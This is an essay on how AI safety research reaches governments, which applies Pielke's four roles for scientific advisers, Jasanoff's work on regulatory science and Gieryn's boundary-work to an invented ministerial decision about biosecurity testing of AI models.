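# Boundary organizations and the credibility of AI safety science in policy

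## How AI safety research reaches governments

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and what might prevent it. Governments use it to decide whether to regulate AI developers, which tests to require before a company releases a model, and how to prepare for misuse. The researchers usually care about the outcome of these decisions. Many entered the field because the risks alarmed them, some have publicly called for particular policies, and many depend on money or access from parties with a stake in the findings. Environmental and health regulators have faced similar difficulties for decades, and scholars in science and technology studies, which examines science as a social institution, have developed terms to describe them. One is "boundary organization," which means a body that works between science and politics and is accountable to both.

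A minister who must decide this year whether AI companies have to submit their models to outside testing faces what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A rule made too early may be ineffective or harmful and then hard to remove, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Waiting for better evidence is not necessarily neutral, either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence served to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, and it sets out 15 goals for regulators. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are technical researchers who know the evidence and also want something done, and the minister will keep meeting advisers like them.

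*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort, social and technical, to prevent harm over a system's life. Alignment is the narrower technical problem of keeping very capable systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Much of this work is awkward because researchers must give grounds for believing that something will not happen. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but a safety researcher wants to know about the other 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues find robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, whereas the case for risks from future systems relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

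### Four routes into government

The most formal route is the scientific assessment, in which experts review existing research for decision makers. The leading current example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations. National ministries then pass the findings on. Australia's Department of Industry, in *International AI safety report 2026*, summarizes them for Australian readers and names the country's representative on the advisory panel.

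Model evaluations produce narrower findings. Evaluators test what a particular model can do or examine a developer's claims about its safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical account of the field in Transformer, describes METR as a nonprofit that exists for this purpose. Evaluations can change what a company does before any law requires it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

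Governments also appoint AI safety researchers to official posts. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. Researchers who join a government bring their own judgement as well as their knowledge, and their colleagues there may find it hard to tell the two apart.

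Researchers can address governments directly through testimony and open letters. Open letters need no invitation; a well-known one in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Written comments on proposed rules are a less prominent form of testimony, but they are easier to study because US agencies must generally invite and consider them before issuing a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of business comments.

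This counts against the idea that companies use the comment process to overwhelm regulators with technical papers, though Tran and colleagues add that companies have other channels, such as lobbying and congressional testimony. Their figures on self-citation are more troubling for readers who want disinterested evidence. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 commenters produced more than half of all self-citations. Organizations that ask for a policy have therefore often produced the research they cite to support it. Citing evidence also does not necessarily influence regulators. Tran and colleagues point to Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

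### How the field produces knowledge

Universities laid the foundations of modern AI, but much of the safety research now comes from companies and nonprofits. This is partly because of cost. According to the publication Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 takes more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also often cannot examine the internals of a company's best models. Companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) shows that company research dominates the citations in safety and reliability research. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer more freedom from commercial pressure, but many of them depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the gravest risks to humanity. The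 largest of these donors that Transformer names, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

People move among these institutions and write papers together. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study of the field's experiments, collaborations and job advertisements, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" that joins universities, firms, nonprofits and governments. The study presents the resulting ambiguity as productive. But the ambiguity also means that a minister can infer less than usual about a researcher's loyalties from the affiliation on a title page.

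Much AI safety research never goes through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent specialists to judge a paper before accepting it. Researchers instead post preprints, which are papers made public before any such review, or write for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where members of the field discuss one another's results. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that covered only peer-reviewed research, by its own account left out a significant part of the field. The main attraction of publishing without peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world."

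Policy comments also cite many preprints, which made up 41.9% of the research citations in the comments Tran and colleagues studied. This share did not differ reliably between businesses, universities and civil society groups once the analysis allowed for comment length and differences among individual organizations. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest were probably too recent to have done so. For academic work on AI policy, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) found that 2,363 of 6,252 American journal publications from 2015 to 2024 cited at least one preprint from arXiv, the main repository for them.

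When AI safety papers skip peer review, the field loses scrutiny from outsiders. That does not make the papers wrong, and peer review in computer science is itself in poor shape. Transformer describes overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, but the upper bound of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks is 27.8%, so outside checking is unlikely to be the norm.

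Researchers who discuss their work online get criticism quickly, but mostly from people who share their starting assumptions. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer worry that scientists already afraid of "rogue" AI may read too much into a model's odd behaviour, as researchers in the 1970s did with the signing of apes. Companies distort the record in another direction. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking drafts for unflattering implications, and a former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A minister who reads only what companies publish may therefore see a selection of the findings, and cannot easily tell what is missing.

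### The linear model and its limits

In what scholars call the linear model, scientists first establish the facts, without politics, and policy follows. A review of Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* in American Scientist (2008) defines the model as the position that knowledge must always come before action and should sometimes compel a policy. Critics have attacked the model for decades, but *Examining Climate Policy-Making Through a Critical Model of Evidence Use* observes that many people still aspire to it. It appeals to them because it keeps scientists out of politics and lets ministers say that the science left no choice.

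Pielke, a political scientist, tests the model with two imaginary meetings. In the first, fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching and must decide whether to go to the basement. They all want to survive, so facts about the storm's path and force will settle the decision. In the second, the same people must decide whether to permit abortion in their community. More research will not bring them to agreement, because they disagree about what matters. AI policy involves both kinds of decision. Testing can show whether an AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. But two ministers who accept the same estimate of the risk can still disagree about how much medical progress a country should forgo to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

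Sarewitz (2004) goes further in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, arguing that more science can deepen a dispute. His example is the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on a simple count of votes in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, but machines had failed to record a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots. Sarewitz imagines handing the count to disinterested experts. Statisticians would model the machines' errors and psychologists would study confusing ballot designs, but somebody would still have to decide whether to count what voters intended or only what they had properly marked. An unofficial recount by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz argues that in environmental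 disputes, each discipline likewise supplies sound facts that suit one side's values, so both sides can cite real science.

When opponents insist that science alone should decide, they end up fighting over who is a proper scientist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay on Pielke's ideas from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), makes this complaint about environmental scientists who picked apart a sceptic's errors but neglected the larger argument about what sort of world people want.

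The American Scientist review defends part of the linear model. Nearly everyone agrees that it is better to learn the relevant facts before acting, and new knowledge can turn a dispute about values into one that evidence constrains. Expert agreement can even calm a moral conflict, as in Britain, where the Warnock report of 1984 helped create an acceptable limit of 14 days for embryo research. This is a fair objection to the view that facts never narrow a political choice. But the reviewer presents the British limit as a negotiated consensus, and Parliament could not have set it from embryology alone.

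### Who draws the line around science

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for people's efforts to draw, defend or move the line between science and non-science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science when authority, money or independence is at stake, rather than the philosophers' question of what makes science unique.

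One of his cases is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that George Combe's religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, that his theory could not be properly tested, and that only trained specialists could assess it. Combe answered that the specialists could not judge him fairly because most of them had already expressed their contempt. The university refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused phrenology a section. Combe's theory was wrong, but the dispute was partly over who was entitled to judge it, and each side used the other's prior commitments as a reason to exclude them.

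Gieryn's modern case is a US National Academy of Sciences panel that in 1982 opposed new controls on scientific communication, which some officials wanted in order to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. The panel separated basic research from its technological uses to protect universities from the controls, and it justified public funding by stressing how much technology owed to basic research. The two claims are compatible, but the panel drew the boundary between basic research and technology differently within a single document to suit each aim. Gieryn concludes that boundary-work is likely when a profession wants to expand its authority, shut out rivals or protect its autonomy.

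AI safety has seen a good deal of boundary-work. According to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, most academics treated alignment as "very fringe" until recently, and another researcher compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. The field has since gained a place in computer science departments. Leaving policy recommendations out of an assessment also draws a boundary, which protects its writers from being accused of doing politics. Calling these examples boundary-work does not settle whether the boundaries are sensible.

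### Negotiating the line

*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares four American cases to find which arrangements produced advice that an agency could use. Jasanoff distinguishes research science, which has open-ended schedules and is accountable to professional peers, from regulatory science, which must meet legal deadlines, often relies on unpublished studies, and is accountable to legislatures, courts and the media as well. Much of the AI safety work that governments use resembles regulatory science.

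Two of her cases concern the Environmental Protection Agency. When the agency reviewed the air-quality standard for ozone in the late 1970s, its official scientific advisers criticized the evidence. The agency turned to a friendlier committee and declared that some disputed questions, including what counted as an "adverse health effect", were policy and so not for the advisers to decide. A lawsuit and wide criticism followed. In the next review, the agency's staff met the advisers at least twice and let them discuss those borderline questions, and the advisers came to support a contested method of assessing risk. The second case concerned Alar, a chemical that apple growers used. Here outside scientists acted more like a court. They found flaws in every animal study of Alar's cancer risk, and the agency postponed action. Later tests by the manufacturer appeared to confirm the danger, environmentalists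 suspected the panel of siding with industry, and the public put more trust in an advocacy group's own assessment.

Two Food and Drug Administration panels differed in a similar way. A panel on sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions, heard consumer groups, the food industry and scientists at a public meeting. It then changed its advice from warning labels to a ban on some uses, and the agency's partial ban met no serious opposition. For the sweetener aspartame, the agency set up a board of three scientists that kept fact-finding strictly apart from policy. The board wanted more tests for brain tumours, but the agency approved the sweetener for certain uses without waiting for them.

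Jasanoff concludes that advice works better when scientists and officials negotiate the uncertain area between science and policy than when they set a boundary beforehand and argue across it. Her four selected cases cannot prove a general rule, and she acknowledges that the agency had also improved its ozone methods between the two reviews. She still wants scientists to keep a separate institutional place, because their endorsement carries less weight if they appear to have political ties. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, her later summary of this work, she holds that giving advice itself creates the boundary between science and policy.

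The American panels advised agencies that had legal powers and defined decisions to make, advantages that AI advisers often lack. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, Bengio and colleagues report. Some people affected by AI policy fear catastrophe, while others fear losing a cure or an industry, and each can find a qualified researcher who agrees with them. Because every adviser has values, any body that advises governments on AI needs a way to make its advice trustworthy to people who do not share them.

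## Four roles for scientists in policy

Advisers who cannot set aside their values can still be clear about what kind of advice they are giving. Pielke wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007) largely to persuade scientists to do this. Its opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, describes four ways an expert can deal with a decision-maker. He derives them by combining two views of democracy with two views of science.

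He names one view of democracy after James Madison, the fourth US president. On this view, policy comes out of a contest among interest groups, and scientists join in like anyone else, using their knowledge to support a side. He names the other view after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. On that view, experts work out the options, and the public and its representatives choose among them. Jasanoff, who reviewed the book for American Scientist, thinks "guided democracy" would be a better name for this second view.

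The views of science are the linear model discussed above and what Pielke calls the stakeholder model. Supporters of the stakeholder model doubt that science for policy can be free of values, and they think those who use the science should have some influence on what researchers study.

| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: interests compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
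| **Schattschneider: experts set out options** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke explained the roles with a sick child in a column of April 2007, which appears in his collection *Pielke's Perspective* (2015). Al Gore had just told Congress that if your baby has a fever you go to the doctor, and if the doctor says to intervene, you act. Pielke noticed that the parents in this story have nothing to decide. Real doctors can treat parents in several ways:

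- A pure scientist reports findings and stays out of decisions. This doctor publishes a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fever, and the parents may or may not come across it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from a decision maker and recommends no policy. The parents ask how the risks of ibuprofen compare with those of acetaminophen, and the doctor tells them.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The doctor hands over a packet and says to give it to the child.
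- An honest broker clarifies or widens the range of options. The doctor goes through the possible treatments, including waiting, explains what might follow from each, and leaves the parents to choose.

The arbiter and the broker are easy to confuse because neither recommends anything. In *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023), the philosopher Joe Roussos compares the arbiter to a human search engine. The broker, by contrast, tries to understand the decision maker's problem. If a minister asks the wrong question, an arbiter will answer it correctly, while a broker should tell her that it is the wrong question.

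Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, gave something close to an arbiter's advice in 1978. Pielke tells the story in his lecture *Lessons from 50 Years of Science Advice to the US President* (2015). Carter's political staff wanted a national goal of drawing 20% of energy from renewable sources by 2000, and they urged Press to endorse it. He declined because he thought the goal was laudable but unachievable. Carter adopted it anyway, and Press later said this was reasonable for a president to do.

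"Honest" is a slightly unfortunate word for the fourth role, since it suggests that the others are dishonest. An issue advocate can be scrupulous about facts. In the Berlin lecture, Pielke imagines a local who wants a visitor to eat at McDonald's and hands him an accurate map that shows every McDonald's in the city and nothing else.

Some reviewers read the book as an attack on advocacy by scientists. Pielke responded in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences* (2009) by quoting with approval two reviewers who had defended him on this point. They wrote that he accepts advocates who are open about what they are doing and objects only to those who pass off a political preference as a finding, which he calls stealth issue advocacy. He does think there are too many advocates relative to brokers. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he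 warns that issue advocacy "overwhelmingly threatens" the other roles.

Some people in AI governance want the balance to shift further towards advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, urges the field to judge its work "by minds moved, not by clever papers", and points out that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society had. Pielke accepts, in a newsletter series with the same title as the closing chapter, that an honest broker is unnecessary when advocacy groups together cover the available choices. With meetings split so unevenly, officials may well not hear the whole range. That is as good a reason to have a broker as it is for the weaker side to advocate harder, as the post recommends.

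### When each role fits

Pielke bases the choice of role on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. Where people broadly share values and the uncertainty is manageable, he recommends acting as a science arbiter if there is a specific decision to inform and as a pure scientist otherwise. Where values conflict or people contest the science itself, he recommends acting as an issue advocate to reduce the choices or as an honest broker to expand them.

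The two imaginary meetings described earlier, about an approaching tornado and a vote on abortion, are the extreme cases, which Pielke calls "tornado politics" and "abortion politics". In *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, the economist David Pannell adapts the first so that it contains a real choice. You can go down to the basement, which is fairly safe, or drive to a shelter that is completely safe, though being caught on the way would be deadly. A good forecast of the storm's timing could settle the choice, and the forecaster is most useful if she leaves the decision to others. In Pielke's list of contrasts, which Pannell reproduces, people facing a tornado want a comprehensive analysis so that they can compare their options, while people arguing about abortion want a selective one that justifies a position they already hold. Pielke does not think either kind of politics is better.

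An arbiter can get into trouble by answering a factual question when the underlying dispute is about values. Pielke's example is emergency contraception in the United States. Under President Bush, officials asked a scientific committee at what age the "morning after" pill becomes dangerous. The committee found no difference in risk between a girl of 13 and a woman of 25, but the administration insisted on a threshold at 18. Under President Obama, a new committee again found no threshold, and the administration settled on 17. The committees had answered the safety question correctly, but according to Pielke, both administrations wanted to avoid a fight about minors buying contraceptives without their parents' consent, and presented the age limit as a matter of safety.

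### One question, four answers

Suppose a minister is considering a rule requiring companies to test powerful AI models for biological misuse before releasing them, in case a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, lists a Stanford demonstration of AI-assisted biological design among the events of 2026 that made such scenarios look "considerably less hypothetical". The four advisers in this example and their findings are invented.

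The pure scientist has run a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with an AI model's help and some with only a search engine. She publishes the results in a journal, leaves the minister's staff to find them there, and starts on the next trial.

The science arbiter answers factual questions when policymakers ask them. If a minister asks how much a model helps novices, for example, the arbiter might reply that in a trial it raised the share who completed the hardest step from one in twenty to one in eight, but that the novices worked with a harmless organism and the result may not carry over to a dangerous one. If she asks whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model, he might say that it usually would, but not if a user later removes the safeguards. He would leave the decision about whether to pass the rule to her. Researchers already work on such factual questions.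 The *Annual Report 2025* from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, mentions an analysis of which AI capabilities experts believe would really increase biological risks.

The issue advocate tells her to pass the rule and forbid any release until an outside laboratory has done the test. A second issue advocate, with equally good credentials, tells her to reject the rule because it would slow vaccine research and protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. The two advocates may agree on every number the arbiter gave.

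The honest broker gives the policymaker a list of options. She could keep relying on voluntary tests. She could require companies to test their own models and publish the results, or to pay an independent laboratory to do it. She could apply the rule only to models above a certain level of ability, or let companies release a model generally but restrict its biological functions to vetted researchers. She could also pass a rule that expires after two years unless the results justify renewing it. For each option, the broker explains what it would cost, who would pay, and which dangerous models it would probably miss. The temporary rule draws partly on *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that policymakers respond to expert disagreement about risk by finding ways to produce evidence faster.

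Part of the minister's problem resembles the tornado example. Almost nobody wants a novice to be able to start an epidemic, so people who disagree about the rule could still change their minds if they learned whether models really help, whether tests detect that help, and whether safeguards hold. But meteorologists have observed many tornadoes, while nobody can run the experiment that would settle how often a model's help leads to an attack. So the uncertainty is not manageable, even though the values are shared. Under Pielke's rule, that is enough to make the question unsuitable for an arbiter, although an arbiter can still do useful work on parts of it.

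Other parts of AI policy resemble the abortion debate, in that a better trial would not settle them. One is whether a company should have to show that its model is safe or the government should have to show that it is dangerous. Another is whether a state may restrict the release of a model when it would not restrict a textbook containing much of the same biology. A third is how much medical progress to trade for safety.

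The two kinds of question also overlap. Suppose the minister asks the arbiter for a yes or no on whether this model is dangerous. Roussos recounts the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that accepting any hypothesis means deciding how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Wrongly calling the model safe may contribute to an epidemic, while wrongly calling it dangerous holds up a product. When the arbiter picks a threshold for the evidence, he weighs those two errors on the minister's behalf. He can leave more of the weighing to her by giving a range instead of a verdict, but he will already have made smaller choices of the same kind in designing the trial and classifying its results.

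The wording of the law can make this much worse. In *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler criticizes Pielke for writing as though scientists politicize science mostly by their own choice. Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate it in prescribed ways, so opponents have every reason to fight over the finding. In the 1970s the agency had to spend effort on lead from smelters even though everyone knew most of the danger came from cars. If the minister's rule banned any model that gave "significant help" to a novice, companies and campaigners would fight over the arbiter's trial, however carefully he kept to his role.

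### Who writes the list

Somebody decided what to put on the broker's list, even if it looks neutral. The list above omits an outright ban on the most capable models, and it omits repealing existing rules to let companies release what they like. Some readers will think both omissions were sensible, while others will think the broker had decided the matter before the minister saw the paper.

Scientists also shape such lists before any broker writes one. Roussos shows this with a simplified version of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods. A planner wants protection against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If the sea rises by less than 30 centimetres, the present barrier is enough. For a rise of up to 70 centimetres she needs a cheaper replacement, and beyond that a more expensive one. She cannot know which barriers to consider until scientists tell her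 how far the sea might rise. Once she has the two replacements in mind, she must ask the scientists how likely the rise is to exceed 70 centimetres. The options and the science develop together, so nobody can wait until the science is finished to draw up the options. Similarly, if the minister's scientists think that any competent user can remove a model's safeguards, an option to require safeguards may never reach her.

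Pielke concedes much of this. In Berlin he said that a perfect honest broker "would be useless", because a visitor handed a list of every restaurant within ten kilometres would starve before finishing it. He puts the McDonald's map at one end of a spectrum and the complete list at the other, and says that a guidebook is still very different from the map. He is right, and this is enough to preserve the distinction between brokers and advocates. But it makes the distinction a matter of degree, and Pielke does not say how many options a broker can leave out before becoming an advocate. A broker could at least check that the list includes the option each side of the dispute favours, described in terms that side would accept.

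Jasanoff doubts that a longer list of policies is always better. In her American Scientist review, she responds to Pielke's complaint that climate scientists had narrowed the debate by backing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, when the science could have supported many other policies. She argues that a treaty keeps governments talking and that they may revise it, so supporting Kyoto could be a way of supporting further discussion. She would prefer experts to act as "honest brokers of scientific alternatives" who are open about the limits of their knowledge. An adviser in this narrower role could tell the minister how uncertain the trial results are without listing any policies.

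The 4S essay on Pielke offers another alternative, political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". Lindblom thought no analyst has the time, information or freedom from values to serve the public interest as such. His partisan admits to working for some interests but looks for steps that opponents can accept, rather than trying to close off other people's choices. The essay's example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms there pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find safer substitutes they can afford, without first having to prove how dangerous each chemical is. In the minister's case, a thoughtful partisan of testing might develop a test so quick and cheap that companies stopped resisting it. This approach is appealing, but it tends to produce small changes, as the essay admits, and it would be little use to a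 minister who believed she had one chance to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether the roles stay separate

In a 2008 review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Bruce Smith found that the categories blur when applied. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, which Pielke accuses of stealth advocacy. Smith asks whether the IPCC means to be an adviser or a broker and slips into advocacy by mistake, or whether its work simply involves all of these roles. The *International AI Safety Report* is also hard to classify. It recommends no policies but, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, does address how to mitigate the risks. An arbiter would not normally volunteer ways to reduce a risk, while a broker would also compare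 them as policies.

Individual scientists also drift between roles. Pannell, who likes the scheme, realized, looking back on his dealings with policymakers, that he had played all four "without hardly being aware" of shifting. Roussos recounts a case from Jasanoff's research in which the Environmental Protection Agency asked scientists to judge a pesticide's safety. The scientists knew what the agency would do with their answer, and they began to consider what farmers would use instead and what precedent a ban would set. Blaming them would be odd, since a thoughtful person in their position would wonder about the same things.

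Pielke defends the roles as ideal types. In the opening chapter he grants that the real world rarely conforms to them, but holds that any adviser's behaviour comes closer to one than to another, so the choice is real. He says that the pure scientist "might not really exist in the real world", except perhaps as a beginning graduate student with funding to follow her curiosity. One of the four roles therefore describes almost nobody. This does little harm when advisers use the scheme as a set of questions to ask themselves before they speak, but more when people use it to classify others, as some do. *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009), a blog post, complains about a columnist who had borrowed the phrase "honest broker" to cast doubt on President Obama's scientific advisers. The blogger thought that Pielke's book was a useful guide for scientists and that the columnist had used it to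 accuse them.

Smith also doubts that policymakers care which role a scientist has chosen, because they assume that everyone has an interest and do not mind. At a conference in 2003 he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist. Lobbyists knew what Congress needed, replied promptly, presented both sides, and would be ruined if caught giving false information. The staff knew the lobbyists' interests and could punish them for lying. Two staff directors are a small sample, but their answer is evidence against the view that advisers must be disinterested to be trusted.

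### Brokers as committees

Smith calls an honest broker with no agenda, institutional interest or prior values "a unicorn". Pielke agrees that such a person would be hard to find. He writes that one individual can rarely act as either a science arbiter or an honest broker on a highly political question, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge. He considers both jobs "best done by committee", preferably an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers. In an interview, *Pielke on the Fringe* (2025), he says the name of his newsletter, The Honest Broker, is an inside joke for this reason. He told his Berlin audience that a brokering committee has to produce a list of alternatives, but its members don't have to agree about the science. A committee with diverse views is less likely to leave out alternatives that any single member dislikes.

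Smith replies that the IPCC is already a broad committee and that Pielke still accuses it of stealth advocacy. Pielke has not found national academies reliable either. Eleven of them wrote to world leaders before the 2005 G8 summit to urge specific action on climate change, and in a column that July he warned that academies that behave like interest groups will lose the standing that makes governments consult them. So a committee may be necessary for honest brokering, but it is not sufficient. Much depends on who appoints the members, what they are asked to produce and whom they answer to, and the book has little on these matters. The *Policy Sciences* reviewers who defended Pielke on advocacy called his failure to develop the broker's role the book's biggest shortcoming, and Pielke agreed that the criticism was "well taken".

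### Pielke's own part in the climate disputes

Pielke studied the costs of weather disasters and argued for years with prominent climate scientists, and several of his examples of bad conduct come from those arguments. In *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker* (2005) he asked what responsibility scientists who claim to be honest brokers bear when advocates use their names. In the book he criticized the environmental scientist John Holdren, who had said that exposing the errors of the sceptic Bjørn Lomborg was "not a political act but a scientific duty". Holdren later became President Obama's science adviser. After Pielke testified to Congress about extreme weather, Holdren wrote a memo about him and posted it on the White House website. A Democratic congressman then asked Pielke's university to investigate whether oil companies had paid for his testimony. In the 2025 interview, Pielke recounts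 these events and says that he took no such money and that the affair began his slow exit from the university. He is now at the American Enterprise Institute and says he supports climate policy, though not quite the policies that environmentalists favour.

This is a reason to treat Pielke's verdicts on particular scientists and on the IPCC with more caution than his definitions, but it doesn't show that the four roles are a bad way to think about advice. In his column on the academies, for example, he advised them to act as honest brokers and widen the range of climate policies under discussion. He also called the existing approach to cutting emissions "woefully inadequate" and said that climate policy "desperately needs new options". He was open about this view, and he may have been right. But someone who thinks the leading option is poor has good reason to ask for a longer list, so in that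 situation an honest broker and an advocate can give exactly the same advice.

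## Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke accepts open advocacy by scientists but objects to stealth issue advocacy, which he treats as a fifth role outside his four. An expert engages in it only when she prefers a policy, she presents her message as science alone, and her audience cannot see the value judgement that connects the science to the policy.

The American argument over embryonic stem cells, as Adler describes it in The New Atlantis, fits all three. Researchers who worked with the cells stressed the cures they might bring. Opponents stressed the promise of adult cells, which scientists can obtain without destroying an embryo. Both camps used scientific arguments, but they were divided over the moral status of the embryo, which a legislator could not determine from any finding about adult cells.

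The hidden preference may also come from a financial interest or religious belief rather than party politics. In his University of Colorado column about the sick child, Pielke asks how parents would view the doctor's advice if they learned that he had received $50,000 from a company selling ibuprofen, or belonged to a religious group that treats children without medicines.

Pielke credits the term to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency, but the two differ slightly about intention. The stealth advocate in Pielke's newsletter "seeks to hide" what he is doing. *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (Lackey 2007) also counts scientists who unintentionally let an unstated policy preference shape their work. George Wilhere, of Washington State's wildlife department, calls this "inadvertent advocacy" and, according to the Star Tribune, considers it professional negligence.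 The three conditions above leave out intention, which makes sense from the point of view of a minister, who is misled either way. But a scientist who advocates by accident deserves a correction rather than an accusation of deceit.

The label is easy to apply too widely, and Pielke may have done so himself. *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010) uses the example of Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US weather and oceans agency. She had told reporters that there was an organized effort to confuse people about climate change, and that her agency's role was to inform people, not to convince them. Pielke found this absurd because she obviously wanted to convince them of something. She did want to convince them that the climate was changing, but that is a factual claim, and she doesn't call for any policy in the remarks he quotes.

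### The damage Pielke fears

Suppose a scientist tells legislators that the research on a pesticide requires a ban. Legislators who oppose the ban for other reasons, such as its cost to farmers, can argue that the research leaves the choice open, which is true but takes some explaining, or they can attack the research. If they attack it, other scientists will defend it, and outside observers may conclude that the science was political from the start. Pielke fears that these observers will then ignore scientists even on questions that science can answer.

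Pielke gives examples in *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006). In 2003 a paper in the journal *Climate Research* argued that the twentieth-century climate was unexceptional compared with the past thousand years. Groups opposed to the Kyoto Protocol called the paper sound science, while groups in favour called it junk. Pielke was more troubled that many scientists' opinions of its merit matched their public positions on the treaty perfectly. One of them suggested to Congress that the paper must be bad because the editor responsible for it had criticized Kyoto.

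The dispute over Lomborg's book on the environment was similar. Pielke points out that Lomborg and his critics agreed about forest policy but disagreed about the science of forests, and largely agreed about climate science but disagreed about Kyoto. Proving him wrong on the facts would therefore have settled little. Sales of the book quadrupled when *Scientific American* published an issue attacking it.

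These stories show scientists taking sides, but they are weak evidence that scientists' advocacy makes opponents attack science. The Week's *Don't feed the climate trolls* cites a poll in which 46% of Republicans saw no solid evidence of climate change, and remarks that Pielke's constant criticism of climate scientists had failed to win such people over. That is a little unfair, because Pielke never said it would. Still, people with money or an ideology at stake may attack inconvenient research however politely its authors behave. Smith, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks Pielke should stop worrying and accept that politicians will use anybody to advance their causes. The next section covers experiments on trust, which test the narrower question of whether advocacy makes scientists less credible.

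### The charge against the IPCC

Pielke's most prominent target is the IPCC, which describes its work as policy-relevant but policy-neutral. Part of his case concerns Rajendra Pachauri, its chairman from 2002. In *Bring the Policy Back In* (2004), Pielke criticized him for writing a foreword to a report in which environmental and humanitarian groups made political demands and linked that year's storms to global warming more firmly than the IPCC did. Pielke thought the report was pretty good, but complained that Pachauri had helped anyone who wanted to accuse the IPCC of bias. Four years later, Pachauri told reporters that rich countries should "get off the back of India and China" over emissions. In *The IPCC, Scientific Advice and Advocacy* (2008), Pielke compared this to the head of the CIA publicly denouncing a foreign government.

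Pachauri was probably unwise to say this while leading a body that promised neutrality. But he said it to reporters as a political opinion, and nobody could have mistaken it for a finding, so by Pielke's own definition it was open advocacy.

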